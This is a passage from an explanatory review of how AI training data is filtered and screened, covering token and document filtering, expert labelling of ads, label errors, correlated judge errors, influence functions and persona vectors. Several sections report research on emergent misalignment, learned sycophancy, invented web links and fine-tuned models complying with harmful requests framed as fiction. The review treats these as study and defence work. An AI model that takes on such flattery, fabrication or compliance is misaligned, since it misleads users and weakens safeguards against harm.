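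Other tests support the same conclusion and don't have that problem. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on scores in non-science subjects or in sciences other than biology and medicine.

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the models' answers to commonly searched health questions, and the token-filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford give the drop in correctness as a factor of 10 in one place and up to 20 in another. Asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The document-filtered model did mention contaminated food, but it named the wrong bacteria.

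These comparisons used the cut-off with the best F1 for each classifier, which could have favoured one of them by accident. Rathi and Radford therefore also varied the cut-offs so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained 521-million-parameter models on the filtered data. When the two methods impaired medical prediction equally, token filtering impaired biology prediction less.

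One worry about filtering is that a model might need to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only has to detect that the words are unfamiliar. That model was worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who wanted it to refuse one and discuss the other would have trouble.

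### Wrong labels and lower cut-offs

Rathi and Radford tested how much accuracy matters by flipping a random share of their best classifier's labels, so that some medical tokens were labeled non-medical and the reverse. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text.

The classifier agreed with the feature-based labels on 89% of tokens, so its error rate was 11% before any flipping. If a is this agreement and r is the share flipped, the new error rate is

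1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

Flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%, rather than 21%, because some flips correct mistakes.

Small increases in label error did a lot of damage when the error rate was low, but mattered less once the labels were bad. Improving labels from good to very good is therefore worth more than the size of the improvement suggests, at least with a fixed cut-off.

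A lower cut-off can compensate for a weak classifier by removing more of both the targeted text and the rest. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 tokens are medical. A high cut-off removes 80 medical tokens and 10 others, leaving 20 medical and 890 other tokens. A much lower one removes 99 medical tokens and 390 others, leaving 1 and 510. Lowering the cut-off therefore reduces the remaining medical text by a factor of 20 and the other text by less than half. A large enough model can still learn most of what it needs from the 510 other tokens, but very little medicine from a single medical one.

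Rathi and Radford's experiments partly support this. As they lowered the cut-off, larger models came closer to the goal of predicting medical text poorly and other text well. Performance on other text also fell, so the method works best for a developer with plenty of data and computing power.

However, they ran this experiment with their best classifier at different cut-offs, so it is indirect evidence for their claim that even bad classifiers can be effective filters. A low cut-off catches harmful documents that score just below the usual limit, but it misses those that the classifier confidently scores as harmless because they are in an unfamiliar language or format. Randomly flipping labels doesn't reproduce that problem either, since it spreads the errors evenly over all kinds of text.

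Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers by giving every token the label of its whole sentence or document. These classifiers were only slightly worse than the one trained on token labels, and they still made effective filters. An expert who can sort documents but has no time to mark individual words could therefore supply the labels for a token filter.

They also used a small, weak classifier to label text for training a larger one. The larger classifier became more accurate than the weak one when the labels were for individual tokens, but less accurate when they were for whole documents.

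### How accurate does a reviewer need to be?

Neither experiment establishes a minimum F1 score for automated reviewers. In Anthropic's comparison, a filter worked with a reviewer that scored 0.94 but not with one that scored 0.96. In Rathi and Radford's, a document classifier that scored 0.941 made a weaker filter than a token classifier that scored 0.894. Those last two scores measure different things, because the document classifier can correctly label a page as medical and still discard its non-medical half.

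F1 is more informative when the task stays the same. Rathi and Radford set token classifiers of varying accuracy to each remove 20% of tokens, then trained models on the filtered data. The more accurate classifiers generally made better filters. A developer can use F1 to choose between versions of one classifier if the test documents resemble the real data, but has to train models on the filtered data to compare different kinds of reviewer.

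How accurate a classifier needs to be also depends on what happens to the documents it flags. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) again used the medical proxy. They used one classifier to select both the documents to remove before pretraining and a smaller set for what they call suppression, which means occasional training steps that push the model to predict medical text badly. They set a much higher cut-off for suppression because mistakenly suppressing a harmless document damages the model's knowledge of its subject, while mistakenly removing one is only a small loss.

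| Cut-off chosen for | Medical documents caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 99% | 45% |
| Best F1 | 85% | about 72% |
| Suppression | 51% | 94% |

(The 72% follows from the recall and the classifier's F1 of 0.78.)

The cut-off with the best F1 would have left 15% of medical documents in the training data. Glarou and Jaggi therefore chose a cut-off that removes more of them, accepting that more than half of the removed documents would not be medical. Their classifier has a much lower F1 than Rathi and Radford's document classifier, but at the cut-off they chose it misses almost no documents labeled medical.

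Those labels came from Qwen3-30B, a language model, which read each document five times and took a majority vote. Glarou and Jaggi compared its labels with their own hand labels on 300 documents, and it reached an F1 of 0.89. This is a better check than reading only flagged samples, because hand labels on unflagged documents can reveal misses, but it is still small. If the 300 were a random sample, perhaps only a few dozen were medical, and a handful of mistakes would noticeably change the estimated recall.

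Glarou and Jaggi's stricter document filter may also explain why token filtering had a smaller advantage in their results. Both papers measured how much medical text a filtered model needed in fine-tuning to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. Compared with document filtering, token removal increased this amount about ninefold in Rathi and Radford's largest models, but only 1.3 to 2.2 times in Glarou and Jaggi's, which had 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. The smaller models could account for some of the difference. But Rathi and Radford's document filter used the cut-off with the best F1, so it probably left more medical text behind and was easier to outperform.

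In absolute terms, the protection was weak in both cases. Glarou and Jaggi's largest token-filtered model needed about 230,000 tokens of medical articles to catch up, roughly the length of two novels. Adding suppression to document filtering raised this to 2.09 million, only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, give a reason to worry about even a few misses. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. They had made the Spanish versions by translation, so they knew the correct label for every story and could choose exactly how many Spanish ones the filter would miss. The filter lost much of its effect when it missed only a small share of them.

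Their alternative is a training method that still works when some labels are missing. They reserve a small part of the model for the unwanted subject and let documents labelled with that subject change only that part. After training, they set the reserved part to zero. An unlabelled Spanish story can change any part of the model, but it mostly changes the reserved part, which already handles Spanish. The method therefore removed more Spanish than filtering did whenever some labels were missing.

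In the story experiment, this method left the model somewhat worse at English than one trained on filtered data. When Shilov and colleagues used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the model needed about 6% more computation to learn everything else. The method also doesn't replace the reviewer, since someone still has to label enough examples to establish which part of the model the subject belongs in.

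It is unclear whether misses will matter more or less in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with size, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. They concede that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get past the filter, or from a search result in its prompt.

Their labels also came from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company building the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data, so it would have to rely on experts for labels or find out whether classifiers can keep improving on weak labels.

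## Sending only the disputed cases to experts: Google's ad-safety labels

A developer that needs expert labels can save the experts' time by choosing which samples they see. Google did this when training classifiers to recognise ads that break its policies. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes the method. A language model labels all the ads, and experts then judge only pairs of similar ads that the model gave opposite labels.

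Google wants to train its ad-safety classifier with few labels because its policies change and new kinds of unsafe ads keep appearing. In the worst case, it has to retrain the classifier on an entirely new dataset.

### One round of the method

Each round has five steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the unwanted content, such as clickbait, and labels a large collection of ads as clickbait or benign.
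2. Software groups the clickbait ads into clusters of similar ads, and does the same separately for the benign ads.
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the software picks out the ads that are closest together but have opposite labels.
4. Experts label both ads in each pair. If there are too many pairs for the budget, those that cover more of the range of ads go first.
5. Software splits the experts' labels at random into two sets. One set tests the current model and the other fine-tunes it for the next round.

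Some invented ads show how a round might go:

| Ad | Model's label | Do experts see it? | What an expert would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors hate this trick for flat feet | clickbait | yes | clickbait |
| Foot doctor shares her trick for flat feet | benign | yes | clickbait |
| You won't believe what these actors look like now | clickbait | no | clickbait |
| Garden hoses, 20% off until Sunday | benign | no | benign |
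| A parcel is waiting for you. Tap to see who sent it | benign | no | clickbait |
| Someone sent you a parcel. Tap to find out who | benign | no | clickbait |

The model gave the two similar ads about flat feet opposite labels, so they go to the experts, who call both clickbait. Fine-tuning on that answer should help the model recognise the same trick in politer wording. The model labelled the ads about the actors and the hoses correctly, and no expert reviews them. The parcel ads also resemble each other, but the model gave both the same wrong label, so they don't form a disputed pair.

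Disputed pairs lie near the model's decision boundary, where its answer changes from benign to clickbait, and labels there tend to improve it the most. Suppose 1,000 ads are ordered from the plainest to the most sensational, and experts would call every ad past a certain point clickbait. A label for the middle ad rules out half of the possible positions for that point, and labeling the middle ad of the remaining range each time locates it exactly after about ten labels. Ten labels for random ads would typically leave more than 100 possible positions. For a simple case, MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets* gives an error that shrinks like 2⁻ⁿ with n chosen labels and like 1/n with random ones. Real ads differ in many ways and experts make mistakes, so the advantage is smaller in practice.

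Random selection is especially wasteful when the content being sought is rare. Fewer than 1% of Google's ads are clickbait, so 500 random ads would contain fewer than five examples. By contrast, about 40% of the ads that Google's experts labelled broke the policy.

### When to stop

Google doesn't treat any label as the truth, because even policy experts disagree about ambiguous ads. In each round, it calculates Cohen's kappa between the experts and between the model and the experts. The rounds end when the model-expert kappa reaches the kappa between the experts, or when it stops rising.

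The first condition makes sense because a model that agrees with an expert as closely as another expert would has little left to learn from more of the same labels. Statisticians have also developed formal tests for whether a model can replace an annotator. The second condition only saves money, because it ends the process when more labels no longer help, even if the model is still poor.

A plateau is also hard to recognise with so few test ads, about 150 by the end of Google's harder task. If 40% of them broke the policy, a kappa of 0.38 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.15, so a real gain of a few hundredths between rounds could easily look like no gain.

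### A few hundred labels against 100,000

Krause and Chang tried the method on two small language models, Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters) and Nano-2 (3.25 billion). Each model learned a simpler task and a harder one. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 crowd-worker labels per task, around 95% of which were "benign".

| | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
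| Ads labelled by experts for fine-tuning | about 400 | about 250 |
| Ads labelled by experts for testing | about 250 | about 150 |
| Kappa between experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Kappa between crowd workers and experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model with crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model with expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Smaller model with crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model with expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

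(The last four rows are kappas between the model and the experts. One caption in the post gives 450 training ads for the simpler task instead of 400.)

The larger model improved by 55–65% with a tiny fraction of the labels. The smaller model did as well with a few hundred expert labels as with 100,000 from the crowd. Its small size probably limited it, since neither kind of label helped it much.

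No model reached the experts' level, and every run ended because the scores had stopped rising. On the simpler task, the larger model closed 44% of the gap between its crowd-trained score and the experts' agreement with each other, and on the harder task it closed 27%. Its final scores, reached without the crowd workers' labels, were slightly below those workers' own agreement with the experts, so it was a worse judge of disputed ads than they were. A model may still be the best Google can do, because people can't look at every ad.

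The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production, for which Krause and Chang give no agreement scores. The reduction in the experiments was 220-fold to 400-fold. The saving in money is smaller still. The simpler task took about 1,300 expert judgements, counting the test ads and two experts per ad, so the method would cost more than the 100,000 crowd labels if an expert's judgement cost over 77 times as much as a crowd worker's.

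It is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing disputed ads, because the two training sets also differed in who labelled the ads and how many broke the policy. Google could have separated these effects by asking experts to label a few hundred random ads, or crowd workers to label the disputed ones.

Label quality seems to matter a lot. Krause and Chang report that they need a kappa above 0.8 between experts to beat crowd labels reliably. This threshold is demanding, but it can't be a strict minimum, because the larger model improved on the harder task with an expert kappa of 0.78. The kappa between the volunteers who rated web pages for DCLM can't have been much above 0.4, so this method might not have worked with their ratings.

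All of this comes from Google's own account of one field, ad safety. The account gives no margins of error and doesn't identify the two tasks, and nobody outside Google can repeat the experiment without access to the ads.

*Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Google and the University of California, Los Angeles, gives some separate evidence that disputed cases are useful. The researchers generated images near the limits of a safety policy, had language models label them, and put four of them into a classifier's prompt as examples. They tested the classifier on more than 3,000 real ads with expert labels. Most of the improvement came from adding the written policy to the prompt. Adding examples drawn from 50 disputed images then reduced the share of missed violations by another 2.8 percentage points, while examples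 drawn from 350 images chosen without regard to disagreement increased it by 1.4 points. The differences are small, and the same method gave worse results with an older set of models.

### An older way to find wrong labels

Researchers were using disagreement to direct human checking before language models could label data well. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a method called confident learning to look for wrong labels in ten popular datasets. A model predicts the label of each sample without having trained on that sample. From these predictions, the method estimates how many labels are wrong, and flags that many samples, starting with those where the model most strongly prefers a different label. (Other methods look for mislabelled samples by estimating each one's effect on the model.)

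Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged sample or, in the two largest datasets, at a random selection of the flagged samples. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five supported it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, ranging from 15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 90% for AudioSet, a set of sound clips. In ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the workers checked only the 5,440 flagged images out of 50,000 and found 2,916 wrong labels.

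The flags can be much less accurate. *Wake Vision* (2024), which describes a dataset for recognising whether a person is in a picture, reports that only 13% of confident learning's flags in one set and 16% in another were real errors. It concludes that the method needed too much human work to use on the dataset's much larger training sets.

Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels in an average dataset were wrong. This is a minimum because nobody had checked the labels that the method didn't flag.

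### Mistakes that nobody disputes

Google's method has the same gap. The two parcel ads in the example would stay in the data labeled as benign, and no expert would review them. A later round might catch them if fine-tuning changed the model's label for only one of them. But if the model keeps mislabeling every ad of that kind, no disputed pair will appear. There could be many such ads at the start, since the first model catches only a small share of violations.

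Google's test can't reveal these mistakes either, because the test ads come from the same disputed pairs. A model could match the experts on all of them and still miss every parcel ad. Most ordinary ads are probably easier than the disputed ones, though, so the kappas may understate how well the model performs in everyday use.

In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) measured how much a disagreement filter can miss. They reviewed all the labels on 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, which the dataset's makers had sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. In the 40,000 pages of the test set, 4,719 labels were wrong or doubtful. They then used eleven models to check how many of these the automatic methods would have found.

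| Pages that people would check | Share of the wrong labels found | Share of the flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Those flagged by confident learning | 10.5–22.8% | 39.7–57.1% |
| All those where the model disagrees with the label | 23.5–38.4% | 38.3–53.3% |

Even the broader rule missed more than 60% of the wrong labels, because the model had predicted those same labels. With confident learning, the most accurate of the eleven models found the fewest errors.

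This is probably because the models had learned from training pages with the same mistakes. The dataset contains 3,253 memos labeled "letter", so a model trained on them will learn that such memos are letters, and a better model will learn this more thoroughly. Northcutt and colleagues had similarly noticed that larger models were more likely than smaller ones to reproduce the wrong labels in their test sets.

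The exact figures won't carry over to ads. Google's model starts from a written description and then learns from experts, so it has fewer wrong labels to copy. Larson and Leach had to write their own definitions of the categories because the dataset's makers never published any. Some of the errors may therefore be differences of opinion about what counts as a letter. But the result is still a good reason not to assume that undisputed labels are correct. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes a review of 46 cases where models and annotators differed, and speculates that shared mistakes are very rare or don't exist, though nobody had checked.

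### Would more models help?

A developer could have several models label each sample and send experts the samples whose labels differ. This works only if the models make different mistakes, and recent studies suggest that they often make the same ones.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several models grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. One of them, Jev, chooses from fixed answers and reports its confidence. Where Jev was most confident in a wrong answer, three language models had given the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence cut-off with hindsight. Such a system can save a lot of money because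 Jev is far cheaper to run, but it corrects few of the mistakes.

In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to work out why students had gone wrong in 100 extracts from mathematics tutoring. The models agreed well with one another (kappas of 0.755 to 0.781) but less well with the human reference labels (0.524 to 0.597), partly because all three were too ready to conclude that a student had misunderstood a concept. The task is also hard for people, as the two researchers who made the reference labels had a kappa of 0.588 before they discussed their differences.

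The value of extra judges falls quickly when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. By the usual formula, n judges with correlation ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent judges, which matches the researchers' figure. If the correlation stayed at 0.21, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

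Using copies of one model as annotators is likely to work worst. In *CARGO* (2026), two annotators built from the same language model checked 40 items, ten of which contained a planted mistake in a procedure, such as a missing step. The annotators disagreed enough to need a third opinion on only one item, but even with the model that settled that dispute, they caught only three of the ten mistakes.

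Liu and colleagues' system has this weakness. Its first three raters are separate calls to one model, and disputes go to stronger models instead of experts. Of 392 generated images, 347 passed the first stage without any disagreement and only 11 (2.8%) reached the stronger models. The researchers didn't check the final labels against experts, but they had two experts label 100 images that the system had selected using disagreement and 100 that it hadn't. The experts disagreed on 24 of the first group and 17 of the second, a difference that could easily be chance. Disagreement between models may therefore be a poor guide to which cases experts find difficult.

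### Random checks of the undisputed cases

The obvious remedy is to send experts some undisputed samples too. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a careful version of this, in which language models looked for faulty tasks in a cybersecurity test. The models disagreed on 107 tasks, which went to experts, and agreed on 1,400. Two reviewers then independently checked 90 of the 1,400 without seeing the models' answers. They changed two labels, both on tasks where the models had reported a fault that didn't exist. The sample deliberately included extra tasks that the models had labeled faulty, so two in 90 isn't the error rate for all 1,400.

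Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that errors are rare. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, used pairs of models to transcribe French medical directories from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The system accepted an entry's name, address or other field when both models in a pair agreed on it. People checked 60 accepted fields at random and found no errors, but the error rate could still be as high as about 5%, which would mean more than 500 wrong fields among those accepted. Yi had calculated that fewer than 0.4% should be wrong if the models' errors were independent, but supporting that figure would take about 750 checks without an error. The models do sometimes make the same mistake: in a separate test on one page, both models in a pair misread "Taibout", which the printer had split across two lines, as "Taitbout", and the system accepted it.

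For *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound, two people reviewed cases on which two language models had agreed. The paper reports over 95% agreement between the reviewers on where the errors were, and concludes that agreement between the models is reliable. But two reviewers can agree that the models were wrong, so the more useful figure is how often they overruled the models.

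Checks also need to continue if the data keep changing, as ads do. For *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems with several images, senior reviewers rechecked a random 5% of the new and revised examples every week without knowing who had labelled them.

Random checks would still miss most rare violations, just as random checks of LAION-5B would probably have missed its illegal images. Experts could learn more by reading a few ads from every benign cluster, including clusters with no disputed pairs. If the parcel ads had a cluster of their own, reading any two of them would expose the mistake.

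## Judging a sample by its effect on the model

Google's models and experts judged each ad by its content. Data attribution measures or predicts a sample's effect on the model, so it can flag text that no reader would object to. But nobody may be able to explain why the text was flagged.

### How an influence function works

An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate what retraining without a sample would show. Let f be a number that measures a behaviour, such as the probability of a particular harmful answer. If sample z gets slightly more weight in training, f changes at a rate of about

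influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- θ is the list of the model's parameters after training.
- L(z, θ) is the loss on sample z. Its gradient, ∇L(z, θ), is a list of how fast that loss rises as each parameter rises.
- ∇f(θ) is the same kind of list for the behaviour. The ᵀ turns it on its side so that the multiplication gives a single number.
- H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each entry in the gradient of the average loss changes as each parameter changes. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

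The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Extra weight on z moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on z. H⁻¹ determines how far they move, which is less where the other samples constrain them tightly. ∇f converts the movement into a change in behaviour. A positive result means extra weight on z strengthens the behaviour, so removing z should weaken it.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) shows that removing one of n samples amounts to changing its weight by −1/n. The predicted effect of removing a sample is therefore its influence times −1/n.

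A model with one parameter shows how accurate this method is. Suppose the parameter, θ, estimates the mean of 1, 2 and 9, and the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². Training gives θ = 4. To predict how θ would change without the 9, let f be θ itself, so ∇f is 1. The gradient of the loss on 9 is 4 − 9 = −5. H is 1, because the gradient rises by 1 for each increase of 1 in θ. The influence is therefore −1 × 1 × (−5) = 5, and removing the 9 should change θ by −5/3, from 4 to about 2.33. Retraining on 1 and 2 would actually give their mean, 1.5.

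The formula gave the right direction but only two thirds of the actual change. It estimates the effect of a full removal by scaling up the effect of a tiny change in weight, which leaves out that 1 and 2 each count for more once the 9 is gone.

With n numbers, the formula predicts (n − 1)/n of the true change from removing one, so the error is tiny for one sample among thousands. The error is larger when a developer removes many samples together. For example, the formula predicts only 80% of the true change from removing a fifth of the numbers. This would do little harm if every estimate were too small by the same proportion, because the samples would still be in the right order.

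In large models, other errors can change the order. The formula assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier, and a neural network's loss has many low points. H may then have no usable inverse, so researchers replace it with a similar table that does. The full table is also too large to write out, because it has an entry for every pair of parameters, or 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. A common shortcut, EK-FAC, treats each layer of the network separately and breaks that layer's part of the table into smaller tables.

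Zhu and Cangelosi checked the estimates on image classifiers by comparing predicted outputs with the actual outputs of models trained on random halves of the data. The rank correlation was 0.50 for handwritten digits and 0.43 for photographs of food, where 1 is a perfect match. The estimates are informative, but a developer who deletes samples based on them will make many mistakes.

### Finding wrong labels

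A sample's self-influence is how much training on it changes the model's loss on that same sample. Most samples have low self-influence because the model can learn the same thing from many others. Other samples don't help the model fit a 3 mislabelled as "8", so it has to make an adjustment just for that sample, which therefore has high self-influence.

Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by self-influence and found that 16 of the top 20 were mislabelled or ambiguous. Some of the 3s looked more like 8s, and one 2 was barely legible.

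This hit rate is not comparable to the 15% that crowd workers confirmed when Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning on MNIST, though it is far higher. Zhu and Cangelosi looked only at the extreme top of their ranking, judged the images themselves and counted ambiguous digits as hits. Northcutt and colleagues also searched the test images rather than the training images.

High self-influence also doesn't prove that a label is wrong. A correct sample of a rare kind, such as a 7 in an unusual national style, can have high self-influence because it gets little support from the other samples. Removing everything at the top of the list would therefore remove the correct samples the model sees least often. Zhu and Cangelosi avoid this problem by proposing the ranking as a way to decide what people should inspect.

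### Screening data for a character trait

Developers often worry about a general trait, such as flattery or malice, that no single test answer captures. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) describes a way to measure such a trait from the model's internal activity. Researchers average that activity as the model processes answers that show the trait, then subtract the average for answers that don't. The difference is a persona vector, a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to the trait.

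To screen a training sample, Anthropic compared the answer in the sample with the answer the model would have given anyway. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula:

projection difference = vᵀ [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, x is the question, y is the answer in the training data, y′ is the model's own answer, and a is the internal activity for each answer. If a flattering training answer scores 3.0 on the flattery vector and the model's own answer scores 2.9 (invented numbers), training on the sample will change the model little. If the model's own answer scores 0.5, training will probably make the model more flattering.

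Anthropic's vectors flagged some samples in real chat data that a language-model judge had missed. Some requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the vector for sycophancy, and some answers to vague questions promoted hallucination. An answer that guesses what the user meant may look helpful to a reader, but it teaches the model to make up missing information.

Kowal and colleagues combined persona vectors with influence functions by setting f to the strength of the trait in the model's internal activity instead of the probability of a particular answer. They wanted to avoid the known tendency of ordinary influence functions to pick samples that share words with the test answer. One answer recommended violent revenge and mentioned identity checks and privacy law. For that answer, the ordinary method pointed to features for legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the new method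 pointed to criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

They tested it on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad sample makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects. They used four fine-tuning sets, containing extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes. Half the samples in each set were harmless. They ranked the samples, removed those at one end of the ranking, retrained the model and had a language-model judge score its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100.

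Removing the top-ranked samples lowered the score in every case, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10–20% could produce a substantially more evil model than training on the whole set. For insecure code, the whole set gave a score of about 1, and the selected samples gave around ten times that.

Much of that result could come from filtering out harmless samples. They made up half of each set, so a method that only separated harmful from harmless samples would also select a higher proportion of harmful ones. The experiment doesn't show that the method can tell the most harmful samples from the less harmful ones.

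The methods differ greatly in speed. The table gives the time each takes to score 1,000 samples, excluding the time needed to prepare the inverse Hessian for the last two.

| Method | What it uses | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | internal activity for the training answer only | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | the same, minus the activity for the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
| Concept Influence | gradients, with the trait as the target | 1,170 seconds |
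| Ordinary influence function | gradients, with a test answer as the target | 1,161 seconds |

The vector filter, which needs the least computation, sometimes failed completely on training samples containing mathematical mistakes, which look nothing like the evil behaviour they cause. It did best on realistic data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open model, on conversations that volunteers had written for the OpenAssistant project, 2–3% of which were toxic. Training on all of them raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of samples that the filter ranked safest produced the same instruction score of 67, but an evil score of 0.8.

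An evil score of 2.3 out of 100 leaves little room for improvement. The more useful finding may be that 5% of the data was enough for the instructions test.

### Which bad advice does the most harm?

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) avoided the dilution problem by using only bad samples. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe advice about careers, and repeated the experiment with advice about cars and education. They asked each model 44 questions, mostly on other subjects, including what it would do as ruler of the world and how to put out a pan of burning oil. A language-model judge graded ten answers to each question from 0 to 9, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned.

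They computed each sample's influence on this behaviour, removed a fifth of the samples and trained again. As a comparison, they ranked the same samples with WildGuard, a classifier that judges how harmful a text is. They repeated each training run 12 times with different random settings. The results for career advice were:

| Fifth of the samples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
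| Random | almost unchanged |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

So some samples were worse than others, and influence scores could be used to distinguish them where a harmfulness score mostly couldn't. The influence scores were informative throughout the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues trained models on one tenth of the samples at a time, the most influential tenth led to a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth led to a rate about 20 points lower.

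The influence scores used the same questions as the final test, which could have given them an unfair advantage. Paulo and colleagues checked this by computing the scores from half the questions, and the results were the same.

Paulo and colleagues also looked for what the influential samples had in common. A language-model judge rated every sample on how wrong it was, how much harm it could do, how vulnerable the user was, how subtle the error was and how confident the answer sounded. Influential samples tended to be more wrong and more overconfident, but the link was only moderate. Selecting training samples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence. They conclude that they have no convincing explanation.

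The most influential samples differed from model to model, which makes their influence harder to explain. For advice about cars, the rank correlation between most models' scores was 0.3 to 0.6, and for careers and education it was sometimes negative. Two training runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with another model's scores instead of its own, the effect was smaller. Some of a sample's influence must therefore depend on the model, and a person can't see that part by reading the sample.

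Influence is still not a good first defence against bad advice. With the worst fifth removed, the model still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. A developer who could recognise bad advice would remove all of it, and WildGuard recognised it almost perfectly when Paulo and colleagues mixed it with good advice.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

Fine-tuning often uses preference data, in which each sample is a question with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. But preferred answers may differ from rejected ones in ways nobody meant to reward, such as length or flattery.

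Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, looks for these differences before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers run both answers through a model and list the concepts active in each with a sparse autoencoder, the tool Rathi and Radford used to label medical text. Statistical tests then show which concepts are more common in the preferred answers. The model is likely to pick up these concepts during training.

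Goodfire's June 2026 announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, claims that these predictions account for 90% of the variation in what models learn (R² = 0.9). Goodfire is building the method into a product, so this figure needs an independent test.

The examples are easier to judge. Most come from Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs behind the OLMo models:

- Training on Dolci made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Goodfire traced this partly to pairs in which the request came wrapped in fiction and the preferred answer played along. Training on a corrected version improved general performance about as much without weakening the refusals.
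- Models began to give more web links on sensitive topics, and nearly all the links were invented. Goodfire's corrections only partly reduced this.
- Models began to praise users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics. General tests of flattery had shown almost no change. Goodfire couldn't fully correct this one either.
- In one group of pairs, the preferred answers were detailed stories about characters passing gas in a pond and killing the fish, and the rejected answers politely declined. After training, the model wrote such stories with enthusiasm.

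A method that finds the fish stories is useful even if the R² turns out to be lower, because nobody would have written a test for them. A person can also read the group and agree that it doesn't belong. The influence scores for bad advice didn't come with an explanation that a person could check in this way.

To check that the method could find a known fault, Goodfire added mentions of goblins to some of the answers. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, often where they were irrelevant. The method identified the cause, and Goodfire tried four ways to remove the effect: filtering out the goblin text, asking for goblins in the training prompts and dropping that request later, pushing the model's internal activity towards goblins during training, and subtracting a goblin score from the reward. The second and third both encourage goblins during training, on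 the principle that if the prompt or the push already accounts for them, the model learns less of a general habit of mentioning them.

Bhalla and colleagues ran the same test with traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence. For broad traits, filtering individual tokens was less reliable than the other three methods, presumably because such traits aren't confined to a few removable words.

An earlier post, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, reports a similar result from simply removing samples. OLMo 2 7B had learned from its preference data to comply with harmful requests that it previously refused. Goodfire removed the samples that its probes, simple classifiers of the model's internal activity, linked to this behaviour. The retrained model showed significantly less of it.

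### Rewriting a sample instead of removing it

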